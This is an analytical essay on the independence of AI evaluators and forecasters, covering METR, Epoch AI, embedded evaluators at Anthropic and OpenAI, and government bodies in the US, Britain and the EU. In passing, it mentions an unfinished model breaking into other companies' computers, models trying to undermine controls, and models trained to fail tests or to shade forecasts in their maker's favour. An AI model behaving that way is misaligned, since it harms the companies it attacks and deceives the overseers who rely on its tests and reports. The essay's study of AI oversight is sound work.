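Under a strict definition, an independent forecaster takes no pay or shares from a developer and doesn't rely on access the developer can withdraw. Few people who know AI well meet that definition, so it is more useful to judge independence separately for money, access, staff, choice of questions and freedom to publish.

Funding threatens an outside group's independence mainly when a developer could hurt the group by withholding it. Independence also depends on what the outsiders can see, who can revoke their access, and who can delay, edit or suppress their results. Staff may be swayed by friends, former employers or hopes for their next job. The choice of questions matters because an honest answer to a narrow question can mislead. An assessor allowed to test only whether a finished model would help someone build a biological weapon will not discover that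 an unfinished one has been breaking into other companies' computers.

The grades in the table measure how far a developer could sway the work of four non-profits, not how good that work is. METR tests models, Epoch AI tracks trends and builds benchmarks, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys forecasters. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, wrote *AI 2027*.

| | METR | Epoch AI | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
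|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Good: donations, but also free use of models | Mixed: donations, and a benchmark that OpenAI funded | Good: charitable grants | Good: charitable grants and donations |
| Access | Weak: deep, but developers can end it | Good: mostly public data | Good: none to lose | Good: none to lose |
| Staff | Mixed: close social ties to developers' staff | Mixed: some left to found an AI start-up | Good: mostly forecasting researchers | Mixed: a former OpenAI researcher leads it |
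| Choice of questions | Mixed: agrees the scope with the developer | Good, apart from the benchmark for OpenAI | Good: sets its own | Good: sets its own |
| Freedom to publish | Mixed: free to give conclusions, but not all the evidence | Good now, but a contract restricted it in 2024 | Good | Good |

METR's grade for financial independence could be lower. METR describes itself on its website as funded by donations, and it reports none from the staff of frontier companies. But developers give it free tokens, which are what they sell. The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that an organisation can't refuse cash, accept tokens worth millions of dollars and still call itself financially independent. The tokens would be a bigger problem if METR paid its staff with them, but it mostly used Anthropic's tokens to analyse Anthropic's data, according to Bot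 Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Donors can also have a stake in the companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Gyges notes that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. An organisation that takes no money from developers can therefore still receive money that comes from a developer's investors, though this does not make Epoch AI an arm of Anthropic.

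Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy* (Transluce, 2026). It took no money from the companies themselves, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. Anthropic's listing in November made many of its employees much richer on paper, so evaluators may soon find it harder to avoid donations from developers' employees.

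### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI paid for, is the best test of these distinctions. Epoch AI released this set of extremely hard mathematics problems in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's funding until then, in a revised version of its paper.

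The following month Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, explained that a contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributing mathematicians about OpenAI. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set Epoch AI held back. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material it had.

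No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke that promise. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems, which may explain the gap between the two scores. Epoch AI was evidently willing to publish a result that embarrassed its funder.

The secrecy around FrontierMath's funding did more damage than the funding itself. If everyone had known in November who paid for the benchmark and who held the answers, mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers could have waited for an outside test before believing the 25% score. Readers can discount a result for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. OpenAI's verbal promise was also a poor safeguard, because nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

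### Access that a developer can withdraw

An organisation that stays outside the companies risks nothing by criticising them, but it must work from what they choose to release. It can learn more by working inside a company, but then it needs the company's continued permission, and the terms of that permission matter. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to describe it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had done that work under non-disclosure agreements, without the access needed for a proper evaluation, and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. As late as June 2026, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

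Amodei's September proposal was meant to improve those terms by having embedded evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

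On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees got desks and company equipment, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Clubic), but it can make them remove evidence.

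METR took no payment for the work behind its first large result, published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, had worked on it since 12 August and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when other developers' models were included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

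In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR could say that Anthropic had used its right to remove material and which findings depended on what was missing.

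Even so, METR's access gave it information that nobody outside could have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

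The public wording was accurate, but it suggested more certainty than the company's own staff had. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Legislators cannot check this work for themselves. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee once had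 to take Anthropic's word and must now take METR's, which is an improvement if METR is harder to sway. METR's critics dispute that it is.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman had promised the same kind of access in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

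In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

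Apollo's rules on publication, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are better in some respects than METR's were in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It has less freedom to publish what employees say. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

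Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but concludes that it does not fulfill Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He cites a report from The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but few assessors could turn down such an offer, and the possibility of one could make an assessor's report less critical long before anyone made it.

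### Pay, friendship and Enron

Karpf thinks embedded evaluators will become either a revolving door or "glorified apprentices". He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and rivals offer its top engineers eight or nine figures. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk to eventually apply to join them. Matching those salaries, he argues, would require money from funders with a stake in Anthropic.

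METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has written that it must hire people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, and so competes with the labs for talent. It can now afford to compete for some of these people. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough to pay its roughly 35 staff $400,000 a year each for five years if it spent the money on nothing else. But it could not match eight-figure offers for even a handful of its best people.

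A waiting period before evaluators can join the company they examined would help keep them independent, and OpenAI's protocols include one. How much it helps will depend on how long it lasts and whether it covers the evaluators' supervisors.

Karpf's historical example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen had staff in Enron's headquarters and earned $52 million from it in 2000, more than half of that for non-audit work. It approved accounts that hid the company's debts until Enron collapsed in late 2001. METR takes no fees, so it lacks Andersen's most obvious motive. But the example also fits poorly with Karpf's own argument. He blames the absence of government enforcement, yet American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. The law still let a client choose its own auditor and pay the same firm for advice.

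Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. METR advises companies as well as evaluating them. In its *November 2025 progress report* (METR, 2025), it listed help with companies' safety policies among its plans for 2026, and it reviews the risk reports that companies write under such policies. It has no consulting fees to protect, but people usually judge rules they helped to write less harshly than others would.

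Gyges's objections concern METR in particular. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

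The size of the team is a simpler problem. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks do about as much as one person does in half a year, and Anthropic has thousands of employees. A team that small can investigate one question well, such as how fast research is going, but it can't monitor everything the company does.

The best defence of METR's independence is its published work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the report's use of a staff survey with a small sample and leading questions. Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later. This is evidence that METR will criticise its host in public and that Anthropic will tolerate it, though neither has yet faced a finding that would delay a product worth billions of dollars.

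Gyges's last objection is that METR has no power over Anthropic that the company cannot take back. The objection stands because nothing obliges Anthropic to keep its evaluators. Amodei seems to accept the point, since in November he included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Until Congress passes such a law, the main consequence for Anthropic of expelling METR would be public embarrassment. That would harm a company that sells itself on safety, but it would do much less harm to a developer that does not.

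### What bank supervisors could and could not do

Amodei cited banking as a precedent because government supervisors work inside large banks. Karpf and Gyges both object that supervisors are there by law. A bank cannot remove its examiners, and obstructing an examination is a federal crime. Regulators can also order a bank to stop an activity, while METR can only publish.

Industry funding threatens an evaluator's independence much less when the payers cannot withhold it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its funding from fees on those banks. The law sets the fees, so no bank can cut them off after a bad report. A levy on AI developers would likewise be safer for an evaluator than donations it must request every year.

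Legal powers did not make bank supervisors sceptical. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had failed to act before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed New York Fed staff and concluded that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and done too little to follow up problems. Staff were afraid to speak up, the need for consensus delayed decisions, and many people had trusted banks to control their own risks. One employee recalled seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

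Having many examiners did not solve the problem either. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase had about 110 resident examiners from two agencies, and they still missed the trades in its London office that lost more than $6 billion.

Even when the law stops a company from evicting its evaluators, they may still be unwilling to contradict people who know more than they do and whom they see every day. The comparison with bank supervisors is therefore discouraging for embedded evaluators, who have the same daily contact without the legal protection. However, METR and Apollo publish their findings, while bank supervisors mostly keep theirs confidential, so outsiders can notice if the evaluators become less critical. A government that wanted its own assessors would have to give them legal powers and have them publish their findings.

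### No company money, but the same friends

A forecaster can be financially independent of AI developers and still think about AI much as they do. Many people who now evaluate AI came to the subject through the same small community as Amodei and Kokotajlo. They tend to share its assumptions, such as that progress follows smooth trends and that the automation of AI research is the event to watch.

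As with correlated benchmark scores, agreement within the community is weaker evidence than it seems. If the errors of METR, Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and a developer had a correlation of 0.6, their four opinions would carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The same applies to critics who share a circle of their own. For example, economists who all learned from the same slow technological transitions may make the same errors.

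Choosing forecasters from outside the circle can make forecasts less accurate. The superforecasters and academics who were further from it were slower to see how fast AI was improving, and the circle's shared assumptions may have been right so far. Someone who wants to use forecasts from inside the circle can ask what its members would accept as evidence against their forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo partly answer this by grading their own predictions in public.

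### When the forecaster is a model

AI developers may soon supply the systems that make forecasts as well as the facts those forecasts rely on. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about the future and compares them with superforecasters. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, but xAI and Google DeepMind had also submitted systems that reached this level.

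"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute could not rule out equal accuracy, but there may still be a difference. The superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on the newer ones. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had already criticised this, along with the many questions on data such as share prices, where a machine's access to records helps more than judgement does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result too. Its article put superforecasters almost 50% ahead of the nearest AI on questions drawn from prediction markets, but by July Cassi's system had overtaken them on those questions.

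An independent body that used a developer's AI model to forecast AI would depend on that developer. The developer could change or withdraw the model, and might have trained it to speak cautiously about the company's products. Putting the same questions to models from several rival companies would expose some of the resulting bias. If Gemini consistently gave Google better odds than Claude or Grok did, any bias would show up in the models' accuracy scores once the outcomes were known.

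Comparing rival models would not reveal a bias they all share. They have learned from much the same text, including the developers' essays and the press coverage that repeated them. If a model predicts AGI by 2029 because thousands of pages in its training data repeat that date, its agreement with Amodei is not further evidence for his forecast. ForecastBench cannot show whether this is happening, because its questions mostly come from prediction markets and from data on conflict, economics and finance. Skill at questions like these did not help the superforecasters of 2022 to forecast AI.

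## Government bodies that assess advanced AI

METR can examine Anthropic from the inside only as long as Anthropic allows it. Governments have their own money and can pass laws, so they ought to be able to assess developers more independently. Britain and the United States both announced institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023. The European Union has since created an office that can fine developers, and two international groups of scientists review the evidence.

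| Body | Legal basis | Answers to | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Commerce Department decision | Commerce secretary, and informally the White House | If the developer agrees |
| National Security Agency (United States) | Executive Order 14409, for this work | Secretary of war and the president | If the developer agrees, for up to 30 days |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Decision by ministers | Science and technology secretary | If the developer agrees |
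| AI Office (European Union) | Commission decision and the AI Act | European Commission | Early notice of very large models, and a right to test models on the market |
| International AI Safety Report | Agreement at a 2023 summit | Its chair, with advisers from about 30 countries | None |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | General Assembly | None |

### The American centre and its three names

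The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before release. Separately, an executive order required developers to send the government the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, according to China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026).

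The institute survived, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that he had ordered the whole executive branch to adopt the term. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a future AI far beyond human ability, while the government now uses "SI" for existing chatbots, so anyone quoting a federal document on the risks of SI will have to work out which meaning it uses.

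The administration hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026. That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and the same as the American institute's first budget in March 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki. At the $400,000 a year that Anthropic has offered for entry-level jobs, $10 million would pay 25 people and leave nothing for computers. Federal salaries are much lower, so the centre can employ more people, but it will struggle to hire anyone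 a developer also wants.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does have access to models, through voluntary agreements with developers. In early May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the agreements also cover joint research and testing after release, and that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives.

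### What the centre tests and what it publishes

According to its web page, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) limits its evaluations to unclassified work on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A tester can demonstrate a risk only in a model that exists, so this leaves out most of what Amodei and Altman warn about. The page doesn't mention estimating what models will do in two years. The centre's closest listed duty is to assess the state of international competition in AI, which involves judging who is ahead and by how much.

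The same page describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and gives it the task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. These roles give the centre its own conflict of interest, because publishing a finding that an American model was dangerous would give foreign regulators a strong argument for regulation.

The centre still releases documents, although the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research. In October, it and two security agencies, including the National Security Agency, jointly issued advice on preparing for AI incidents (NSA, 2026). On 24 November it released a draft on measuring "uplift", or how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. Comments on the draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), are open until 22 February 2027.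 An earlier draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covered the standard scored tests.

The centre's reports on particular models stopped. Congress began asking about this in August, according to the Associated Press. Guidance on testing helps people who run tests, but a legislator who wants to know whether Anthropic is right about its own model needs the test results.

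The latest assessment listed on the centre's web page is of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In April, according to NIST, the centre evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. In late 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes jointly published the results of pre-release tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Both Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so the centre needed nobody's permission to test them or publish what it found. It sees unreleased American models under agreements that the companies also had to accept. This difference could explain what appears on the centre's web page, but so could an administration that only wants to hear about the weaknesses of Chinese models. In both cases, the public learns least about the models whose makers do most of the forecasting.

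### Executive Order 14409

The centre was given no role in the government's most ambitious plan for examining new models, which Trump set out in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and nearly all of the order concerns hacking.

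*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, while the cybersecurity agency protects civilian ones. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they and the government select together. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval. The agencies are to consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director, but the order does not mention the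 centre.

Thirty days of early access is long enough to find out whether a model can hack into a bank, but it adds little to a forecast, because an ability that doubles every four months grows by only about 19% in that time. Officials have the model somewhat longer than that before the public does, since trusted partners get it first. But officials still see only the finished product, not the failed experiments or computing plans that a developer's staff know about.

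In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the order has the NSA's director both set the standard and judge which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She adds that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. On 9 September, more than a month after the agencies' deadline, a group of advocates urged Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to release the framework the agencies had produced and to develop it openly.

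The NSA has a good reason to hide the tests themselves, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, or to fail them and so avoid the label. But an agency can hide its questions and still publish the scores. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST started a separate programme in July that grades models on data their developers have not seen. Publishing scores is harder to justify for hacking than for most abilities, because criminals would also learn which model to steal.

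The NSA also has an interest in how models are assessed that has little to do with industry or party politics. It breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, so a model that is unusually good at hacking would be useful to it. The only agency with the power to call a model dangerous may therefore also want to use it, though this does not mean the agency will misjudge any model.

### The White House Accord

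On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies. He and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the accord has four layers of oversight, including outside audits, and that the White House was considering giving them legal force.

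The accord would make company forecasts easier to check if the outside auditors published what they found and the government made sure the audits happened. By early November, according to the Associated Press, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. Trump had asked them for "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic and OpenAI have let in embedded evaluators, but both had promised to do so before the meeting.

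Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If Basu is right about the optimism, the accord gave executives a political reason to soften their warnings, on top of their commercial reasons to issue or withhold them. There is little sign that it worked on Anthropic, whose prospectus four weeks later still warned of existential risks. But liability pushes companies to list every danger in a prospectus, so a better test would be speeches and interviews, where no law requires executives to mention the risks.

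Days after the meeting, Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He has commissioned a report on the risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks, the council's co-chair, has said that he cannot see what the developers see. The members Trump appointed in March included Zuckerberg and Huang, who run companies with a great deal to gain or lose. The council has no laboratory of its own, so its report on risks that outsiders cannot see will depend heavily on what the companies tell it.

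### Independent of whom?

Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

By the usual test of who funds it, CAISI is more independent of the industry than METR is, because Congress pays for it and no developer donates to it or gives it free tokens. But it is more exposed to political pressure. A president can complain about a METR report he dislikes, but he can replace CAISI's director or block one of its reports, and the public may never find out that the report existed.

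Political control can help the industry or hurt it. Critics told the Associated Press that they feared the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to technology companies. In that case, a company with an ally in the White House wouldn't need any influence over the testers. But a White House that had fallen out with a developer could also press for an alarming report about its model. Officials had already intervened over models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. If the centre published a harsh assessment of either company next year, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the model was dangerous or the White House disliked the company's chief executive.

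Some people think the new arrangement could help the centre. Being close to the president might bring it more prominence and money, both of which it needs on a budget of $10 million a year. Its findings would also be more likely to reach someone who could act on them. Another argument is that elected politicians ought to decide how much risk the country accepts, but they can do so without controlling the test results they rely on, just as a finance minister can set taxes without editing the unemployment figures.

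In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew that proposal too.

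A commerce secretary can currently rename or close the centre, and a statute would make closing it much harder. But a statute protects a body's findings only if it also covers who can dismiss the director and who decides what gets published. The centre's main troubles in 2026 were that it lost two directors and stopped reporting on models, though no one tried to abolish it.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may be acting out of public spirit, and a company confident in its models benefits from a credible examiner. Developers would also rather deal with one federal office than with 50 states. A draft from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would combine a permanent centre with federal rules overriding many state AI laws. The centre could be worth having even if some of its supporters want it to avoid dealing with 50 states.

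### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute has about $80 million a year, according to the Associated Press. It employs more than 100 technical staff, including former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was not created by an act of Parliament. It has always needed companies' consent to test their models before release.

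The institute publishes more about future progress than its American counterpart, using its own evidence. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. It found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute produced that figure itself by building the tasks, running the models and comparing one year's models with the next year's.

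Turning a measured trend into a forecast is hard because the pace may change. If the doubling time stayed at eight months, the tasks would become 2.8 times as long in a year. If it shortened to four months, as it did for software tasks, they would become eight times as long. The institute can measure how fast models have improved, but readers also want to know whether the pace will last. The institute has much the same information on that question as Epoch AI or the AI Futures Project, plus some confidential knowledge of unreleased models.

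Another part of the British government, the Government Office for Science, looked further ahead in 2023, when it published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They differed in how capable the technology had become and who controlled it. The office presented them as possible futures to plan for and did not attach probabilities. That is a sensible way to test a policy, but the scenarios can't be scored for accuracy as forecasts.

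British ministers have also influenced their institute's direction. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and the wider economy, and it later signed others with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So the department that tests the developers' models is also seeking their investment. Unlike the American centre, the institute has kept publishing, and its technical primer of 30 November described automated research less dramatically than some of the companies have.

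### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission with more than 100 staff, has legal powers that the American and British bodies lack. Under the AI Act it can require developers to hand over documents and can test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on companies that refuse. For a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, 3% is almost $2 billion.

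The Act also gives the office limited advance information about new models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will pass a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company usually knows this when it plans the training run, months before it has anything to sell. In principle, the Commission could use the notices to track how fast the largest runs are growing without relying on executives' speeches. But the threshold dates from 2023, and so many models now pass it that the office learns little from a notice unless it states the size of the run.

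The office also receives some actual forecasts, because signatories of the code of practice must estimate when their models will reach a higher tier of risk. It could collect these estimates over the years and check how accurate they were, and nobody else has a comparable set. But the companies make these forecasts themselves, and a company that expects stricter duties in the higher tier has a reason to predict a later date. Meta did not sign the code, so it does not have to give the office an estimate.

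The European Union uses a scientific panel of independent experts to address conflicts of interest. By law, the panel can have up to 60 members, who must be independent of every AI developer and publish a declaration of their interests. It advises the AI Office on which models pose serious risks and how to test them. It can also issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model presents a concrete risk across the Union, and the office can then open an evaluation.

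The panel's legal tasks do not include predicting when AI will gain a given ability. The panel could give the office an informed opinion on the dates a company forecasts, but its alerts concern existing models.

The office is also less independent of politicians than its powers suggest. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, whose government objects to European rules on American technology companies. An official who wanted to fine OpenAI would need approval from people who were also concerned about tariffs. The panel does not have to consider trade, but it has no power to impose fines.

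### Scientists without models

The two international bodies review other people's research, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, and do no testing of their own. Their conclusions therefore depend on what others have published.

The *International AI Safety Report* came out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The report makes no policy recommendations. Countries nominate an advisory panel, but the writers make the final decisions on the content. The United States backed the first edition, published in January 2025, but Bengio confirmed that it did not back the second, published in February 2026. The second edition was published without American backing, but the American centre's reports might not have been.

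It also comes closest of all these publications to a forecast. The 2026 edition considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically. It projected that, if the trend held, AI would by 2030 reliably complete well-defined software tasks that take a human engineer several days. This projection specifies both an ability and a date, and it rested mainly on METR's published measurements, so it did not depend on any developer's word.

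The forecast for 2030 looks too slow. By April 2026, models were completing three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, by METR's measure. Reaching tasks of three eight-hour working days would take three more doublings, or a year if the task length doubles every four months and 21 months at the older pace of seven. Either way, AI would reach that level well before 2030. The forecast assumed a slower trend than the one that followed, as did most of the 2025 panels, and independence from the companies did not prevent this mistake.

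The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose their conflicts of interest, and no more than two can come from the same country or employer. Their task is to summarise existing research once a year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

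The rule on nationality makes the panel hard for any one government to capture, but it also means that most members come from countries with no leading developer, so few will have seen inside a frontier laboratory. This hardly matters for many subjects, such as AI's effects on schools or farming. On the speed of research inside OpenAI or Anthropic, however, the panel can only summarise published work, most of which comes from those two companies.

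## Designs for independent forecasting and technical advice in government

None of these bodies has the job of publishing dated forecasts about AI every year and grading them. Many governments have an office that does this for the economy, and the United States once had one that advised Congress on new technology. Their histories suggest how a public forecaster of AI might work and how politicians might shut it down.

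### What the office would need

The law would first have to give the office a duty to forecast. Staff who could choose their own questions would be tempted to avoid any that might embarrass them, so the law should require dated forecasts on a fixed set of subjects and public grading of past forecasts. Without the grades, people would have to trust the forecasts because the office was official, which is little better than trusting a chief executive's forecasts because he is famous.

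The next step would be a legal right to company data. Public trend lines do not show companies' computing plans, failed experiments or pace of internal research. METR sees some of this at Anthropic, but only because the company allows it.

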